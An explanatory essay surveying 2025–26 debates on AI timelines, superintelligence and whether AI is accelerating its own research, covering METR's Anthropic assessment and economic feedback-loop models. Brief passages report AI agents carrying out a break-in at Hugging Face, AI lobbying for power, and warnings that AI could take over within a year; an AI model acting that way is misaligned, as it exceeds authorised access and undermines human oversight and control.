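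Narayanan had a better argument in the debate, which was that extra thinking would bring only small gains at most tasks. Computers became superhuman at chess because lack of computation limits human players. He thought most tasks were more like writing, where people disagree about what is good, writers need knowledge of the world, and even perfect prose can persuade readers only so far. Kokotajlo answered that his definition of superintelligence requires only that AI be slightly better than the best people at every important task. Narayanan asked why slightly better machines would transform anything.

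Kokotajlo compared AIs to a million aliens, each a little more capable than the best humans, whose population doubled every six months. He said they would outnumber humanity in a few years. That would take thirteen doublings, or six and a half years. His argument depends on how fast people, or the machines themselves, can build chips and robots. It does not require each machine to be much more capable than the best humans, so a limit on how good writing can get does not refute it.

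Narayanan said that small gains were the rule outside areas such as AI research itself, which he called "a purely computational problem". He did not pursue this concession, though Kokotajlo's chain starts with AI research. If AI research resembles chess, the argument about writing does not affect the first half of the chain. It applies only to what superhuman AI researchers could do for law, medicine and the rest of the economy. For those fields, Narayanan used the same bottleneck argument as Clancy and Jones, and pointed out that instant access to facts on the internet had not made office workers ten times as productive.

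### Power rather than intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think a capable machine has only as much of it as people allow. Narayanan said that the alien colony was a choice, because governments could refuse to let AI own wealth and companies could refuse to let it act without supervision. He mentioned Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information. He predicted that fear of such liability would force hospitals, banks and law firms to find good ways of controlling AI before they used it for anything serious, so what the AI companies did mattered less.

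The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 counts against this last claim. OpenAI's own agents carried it out, so the precautions of hospitals and banks were irrelevant.

Kokotajlo agreed that capability differs from power, but expected capability to lead to power. He predicted that companies with superintelligent AI would tell the government that China was about to use its own, and that the government would give way, perhaps after lobbying by the AI itself. Narayanan expected a public backlash strong enough to stop this. He also worried that predictions of an arms race help to cause one. Kokotajlo called this his greatest concern about *AI 2027*, but he had gambled that, since the companies were aiming for superintelligence anyway, a warning would do more good than harm.

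Kokotajlo and Narayanan agreed on more than the titles of their work suggest. Both thought progress would be continuous, with no single day on which AGI arrives. Both wanted more research on controlling AI that may be untrustworthy, and thought a society that puts AI in charge of its factories has already made serious mistakes. Kokotajlo said he would probably give up and spend time with his family once companies had built an army of superintelligences. Narayanan said he would retire even earlier, if national policy became centered on a race to AGI.

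They also agreed that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025, so an ordinary economy that year would not be evidence for either view over the other. Narayanan accepted that very powerful AI by the end of 2027 would make him "massively wrong on the timelines". He added that the world would then be in a bad place if research on control had not sped up too. For 2030, he predicted gradual, task-by-task automation without large-scale job replacement. Kokotajlo thought that by then a network of robots, mines and chip factories could probably keep growing without people. If he was wrong, he expected that language models would have many useful applications but that AI that automates AI research would never materialise.

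### The 2026 essay

In November 2026, as they launched a research organisation, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and hold back its effects. This is consistent with the 2025 essay, which argued that the effects would be slow however fast methods improved.

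They now also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks with answers that a computer can check, at which AI has improved rapidly. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. So AI research, which Narayanan described in 2025 as purely computational, now seems to be one of the open-ended tasks. This strengthens his case by giving him a reason to doubt the first half of Kokotajlo's chain. But it also makes his case easier to refute, because Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

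Kapoor and colleagues agree that superintelligence couldn't quickly cure nearly all diseases while clinical trials take years. But unlike people who treat such bottlenecks as the end of the argument, they ask whether computer simulation and different rules could make trials faster. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If reforms of this kind succeed, AI will change the world sooner than past technologies did, so their forecast of slow change partly depends on governments not adopting such reforms.

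### Has the dispute moved to what happens afterwards?

Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on forecasting AI, thinks it has. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observes that even people who worry little about AI now often expect AGI within ten years. She thinks they stay calm because they expect it to change the physical world very slowly. To make the difference measurable, she asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

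Believers in a fast takeoff expect little change for some months and then centuries of progress within months or even days. Believers in a slow takeoff think AI must first automate the factories that make its chips and robots, but they still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics would answer with a number close to one, because they expect AI only to speed up research modestly or stop it from slowing down.

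Her question separates Kokotajlo from Narayanan well because it assumes the AI exists and concerns only its effects. But she warns that some of the agreement about AGI exists only because people define it differently. Those who expect it within a year or two are more likely to mean a milder form of AI, which makes the wait from AGI to superintelligence look longer. Narayanan also does not quite fit her description. He told Kokotajlo that, under some definitions, he doubted superintelligence would ever exist, and he reports in his 2026 essay that agents still fail at open-ended research. So he and Kokotajlo disagree about when AI will be able to replace AI researchers and about what would follow.

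The philosopher Dan Williams divides the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will be transformed shortly afterwards. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics and is broadly sympathetic to them. But he thinks their best arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, patchier and less extreme than the believers expect. He also thinks the believers have a better record of predicting AI capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

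This describes Narayanan's views in 2026 better than his earlier claim that superintelligence is incoherent. It also leaves out his argument about power, which is separate from speed and scale. Two people could agree on exactly what AI will be able to do in 2028 and still disagree about whether governments will let it run factories without supervision. Kokotajlo's own timetable depends on what governments allow. He said in the debate that the transformation would take longer than a year and be much more gradual if the government regulated the companies and refused them their special economic zones.

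## The 2026 dispute over AI that improves AI

Kokotajlo's timetable depends on how much faster AI research goes once AI does it. Until 2026 people argued about this mainly from theory and from the history of other industries. That year economists worked out more precise conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration, and outside evaluators went into a leading laboratory to measure whether its progress had sped up.

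### The feedback loop in AI research

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power needed for a given performance. Let *R* be research effort. In the usual model,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

where *c* is a constant. Erdil and Besiroglu used the same equation for the productivity of the whole economy, with *φ* in place of *β*. Here *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up AI research, and *β* how quickly improvements get harder to find. The value of *λ* is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

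As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire researchers. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). That rate rises over time if *λ*/*β* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Yudkowsky made the same point with his comparison to a nuclear reactor, but this version has parameters that people can try to estimate.

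With *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, *A* reaches infinity in just under four years or, more realistically, hits some limit before then. With *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 1, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. *A* still has no ceiling, but if the first doubling again takes six months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take about fifteen years, compared with about three when *β* = 0.5.

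Researchers cannot observe *λ* or *β* directly, but they can estimate the ratio between them from past data. If efficiency grew at a steady rate while effort also grew, the extra effort must have just made up for ideas becoming harder to find, and the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists earlier estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for image recognition, and 1.89 for language models. These are far above the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the American economy, so an explosion in software is more plausible than one driven by research in general. But the ranges around the chess and image estimates all include 1, so the data are consistent with both of the cases above.

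### Too few chips for experiments

In the model so far, research requires only thought. In practice, AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training AI models, which takes a lot of computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models took up the other 10%.

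If researchers and experiments matter equally, a simple way to combine them is to let *R* be the square root of their product. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises *R* by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if *λ*/*β* is above 2. In the faster case above the ratio is 1.4, so each doubling now takes 1.11 times as long as the last and the explosion never starts. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, further AI researchers add nothing once the AIs have more ideas than the chips can test.

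Better software could loosen this limit by reducing the computation each experiment needs. If doubling *A* also doubled the number of experiments the chips could run, the original condition would apply again. This argument fails if researchers have to test ideas on very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones, which suggests that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of ways to use better algorithms. They also offer a less discouraging explanation, that laboratories had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on few chips because they were buying more every year.

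The loop can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI eliminates almost all of the computing power that one of them needs. Total efficiency roughly doubles, but further large gains then depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will probably be much better at some parts of model training than at others. An observer could easily mistake a spurt for the start of an explosion while it is happening.

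### Two estimates of the loop's strength

Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the dispute over growth was about AI, not economics, now works at METR. He and his co-authors asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without further growth in chips or staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale.

They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which makes *λ*/*β* equal to 1. The loop therefore sustains itself if doubling the software's efficiency also doubles research effort. By their estimate, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

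They tested this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of what the loop needs.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. The figure also covers only people's own work, while research effort includes experiments too. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little use to a great deal, so the most recent points may have been worth more. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers found them increasingly worth running.

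Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. On that view, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. AI has to learn to do more of them, or the tasks left to humans will slow down the whole process. It also has to get more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because the same chips have to handle more work as it takes on new ones.

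An explosion requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the spread to new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

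The model leaves out experiments, and Tadepalli measures the growth of research effort by the number of staff. If computing power for experiments counts for half of research effort and has tripled every year, the central estimate for efficiency falls from 1.07 to about 0.94. This modest change in the accounting is enough to change the forecast from progress that slowly accelerates to progress that slowly peters out.

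### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The study that led Kokotajlo's group to shorten its forecast lasted from August to October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and received internal training data, as well as test scores for the company's unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models itself. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

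AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower, covering only well-specified tasks. The main evidence that METR could publish is a 1.9-fold speed-up in test scores, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the speed-up falls to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic had progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so part of the speed-up may be one company catching up.

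METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether experiments are about to run short. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other laboratories go faster.

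Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, argued that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
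2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments does not increase, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, which brings the required speed-up to perhaps tenfold.

In informal polls that month, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The match is only weak support, because employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's second step also depends heavily on the assumed weights. To improve algorithms 2.5 times as fast, researchers must work about four times as fast if their labour has a weight of 70%, but 21 times as fast if it has a weight of 30%.

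Code output gives another rough check. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can also double the pace of progress. If each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6%, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, the gains add up to 2.5%. Algorithms would then improve 2.5 times as fast as they would from growth in chips and staff alone. The pace would level off there, and it would fall if companies stopped adding chips and staff. METR's finding of a doubling is therefore compatible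 with both an approaching explosion and a large but limited speed-up. The difference would show only if the pace kept rising well beyond this.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when research moves twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the increase. In August the company said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

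### Google DeepMind, TasteVal and Kaplan

Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes. One new model scored unusually well, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

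AI may have contributed to progress even though the index held steady. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress should slow unless research effort keeps growing, and AI may have supplied the extra effort. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published in late November. He may have meant that AI was supplying this extra effort, or the situation may have changed since October. His remark came without new figures, so it is weaker evidence than the October measurement.

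*TasteVal*, an October study by Jaffe and Sherburn, bears on the shortage of experiments. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 got more out of the same computing power than the human experts who tried the same tasks. If that result carries over to the laboratories' own research, better judgement will partly make up for scarce chips. But laboratories also have to decide which problems are worth working on, and the study did not test this because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks.

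In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used to train Claude models. Outsiders attribute to algorithms whatever part of a model's improvement its computing power does not explain, so these overestimates would have led them to underestimate progress in algorithms. Efficiency may therefore have been growing faster than Tadepalli assumed.

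Kaplan's statement does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic may have found those better algorithms by running more and more experiments. In that case, research effort also grew faster than outsiders thought, and the ratio of the two growth rates might be no higher than before.

### Checkable tasks and judgement

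On 20 November, METR published a broader study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It measured each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original version of this measurement, horizons doubled about every four months. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and progress was still exponential on tasks with answers a computer can check.

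The models did much worse when METR's staff had to judge the work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had found in his own experiment that AI agents write poor research papers, said he was not surprised.

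This weakness affects Tadepalli's result, which uses METR's earlier time horizons to estimate how fast AI spreads to new research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work people still do. If horizons keep doubling every four months, three doublings in a year will leave people with under 7% of the research they do now. If some short tasks require judgement that models lack, people will keep a much larger share.

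How much this would slow research depends on how laboratories make progress. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a company in which 800 of 1,000 researchers refine existing methods and 200 look for new ones. AI can already do much of the refining, which is largely writing code and running experiments. If people make the software 4 times as efficient each year, AI might raise that to 4.8, 8 or 40 times, depending on how many improvements people had missed. Finding new research directions and settling disputes within a company over who gets the chips are harder to automate.

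### Naam's case against an explosion, and Smith's doubts about the question

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power, made a sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on Noah Smith's blog in September. He accepts that AI is superhuman at some narrow tasks and already helps to improve AI. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

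Naam drew on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. The estimate depends mostly on how much one assumes AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A gain of 1.4 times over the same 16 points is about 2% per point. That is about a seventh of what the loop needs, which is in the middle of Naam's range. However, the survey covered people outside the leading laboratories, and the loop depends on how much AI helps researchers inside them.

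As Smith summarises them, Naam's other arguments are that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up, that faster progress takes exponentially more chips and money, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment weakened the last argument within six weeks. The scores of the unreleased models make it harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump in 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. One can still argue this from the public models alone, and Naam had to rely largely on public information.

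The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That alone cannot rule out an explosion, because ideas get harder to find in both cases worked out above. An explosion requires only that AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty grows. But rising costs make it more likely that money or chips will run out first.

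Smith is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that people should spend so much time arguing about it. In his introduction to Naam's post, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and soon will be in most or all. He expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. Naam also expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with almost any other technology. Both men therefore expect more dramatic change than most economists in the 2025–26 survey, who predicted a modest future.

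Smith is probably right that the path matters less than where it leads for someone predicting the economy of 2045, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare. A government with thirteen years can retrain workers, change its laws, test ways of controlling AI and learn from early mistakes. If the same change takes one year, the government can do very little of this. A sudden explosion would also make it more likely that one company gets far ahead, which was the original subject of Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute.

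### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has featured many of these people, published an essay in November predicting superintelligence by 2030. He reasons from mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes proof. Patel says that AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He thinks AI research is such a field, since much of it consists of persistently combining known ideas and testing whether the score goes up. AIs doing this research would also work around the clock at about ten times human speed.

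One reader objected that anyone who uses AI in a real job can see how limited it is. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, largely agrees. He says models are still worse than people at almost everything and cannot even edit his videos. But his argument requires only that they be good at AI research. He expects them to make as much progress in one year as occurred in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting systems could then learn the other jobs. This answers the reader's objection, because a model's failure at video editing is weak evidence of how well it can improve a training method.

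Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. Once a laboratory has a good measure, AI can raise the score, but people have to turn a vague goal into a measure that AI cannot cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as a model's ability to predict text it has not seen. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it can work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He also pointed out that methods invented for one purpose have proved useful for many. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images.

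METR's results support Wu more than Patel on this point. When models designed tests of AI, which is the work Wu describes, METR's staff could use none of the tests. Patel can reply that AI does not need to invent measures if people supply enough good ones. But people would then remain a bottleneck, and AI would have to wait for new measures more often as it exhausted them more quickly. *TasteVal* supports Patel on the narrower question of whether AI can choose good experiments once someone has set the goal.

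Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do that without being experts in any other field, so Patel thinks AI could do it too. Cunningham and colleagues are less confident about filtering because it seems to them like a one-time gain. They think data for later stages of training is more promising, because AI could help build the practice tasks that models learn from.

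### Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil on the next three years

In November Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and said that AI might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until researchers had made AI much safer and more secure, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Christiano had long been associated with a slow takeoff, but a takeover within a year would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output that his definition requires. His warning that AI might take over does not show how likely he thinks that is.

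Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI will be able to take over AI research completely in 2027. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 by default. He also complains that those who changed their forecasts after METR's assessment should have believed the laboratories earlier. The well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 15% to 30%. Many of the new forecasts respond to the same assessment, so their agreement adds little independent evidence, and many of them will be wrong if the real speed-up at Anthropic turns out to be a factor of 1.3.

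Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Erdil founded Mechanize with Besiroglu and now works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil himself said 10% to 20% over the next three years. Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he expected.

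Erdil attributes the difference mainly to the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and little new data. To matter, this loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it stops, enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. But he and Besiroglu argued that AI workers could cause explosive growth in the wider economy by adding to the stock of chips and machines.

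Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn something new, and he expects the automated researchers to fix such weaknesses fairly quickly. His argument would be stronger with evidence that they could do this with the chips they have. If finding a way for models to learn from less data took a long series of large experiments, the supply of chips would limit automated researchers as it now limits human ones.

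The two probabilities are closer than they look, because Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence only four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. He has already moved in that direction. In 2025 he expected AGI in 2045 or later and called an intelligence explosion implausible, but his median for full automation is now 2040.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both think that even Erdil's odds are high enough to require a serious plan, and that nobody has one. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence.
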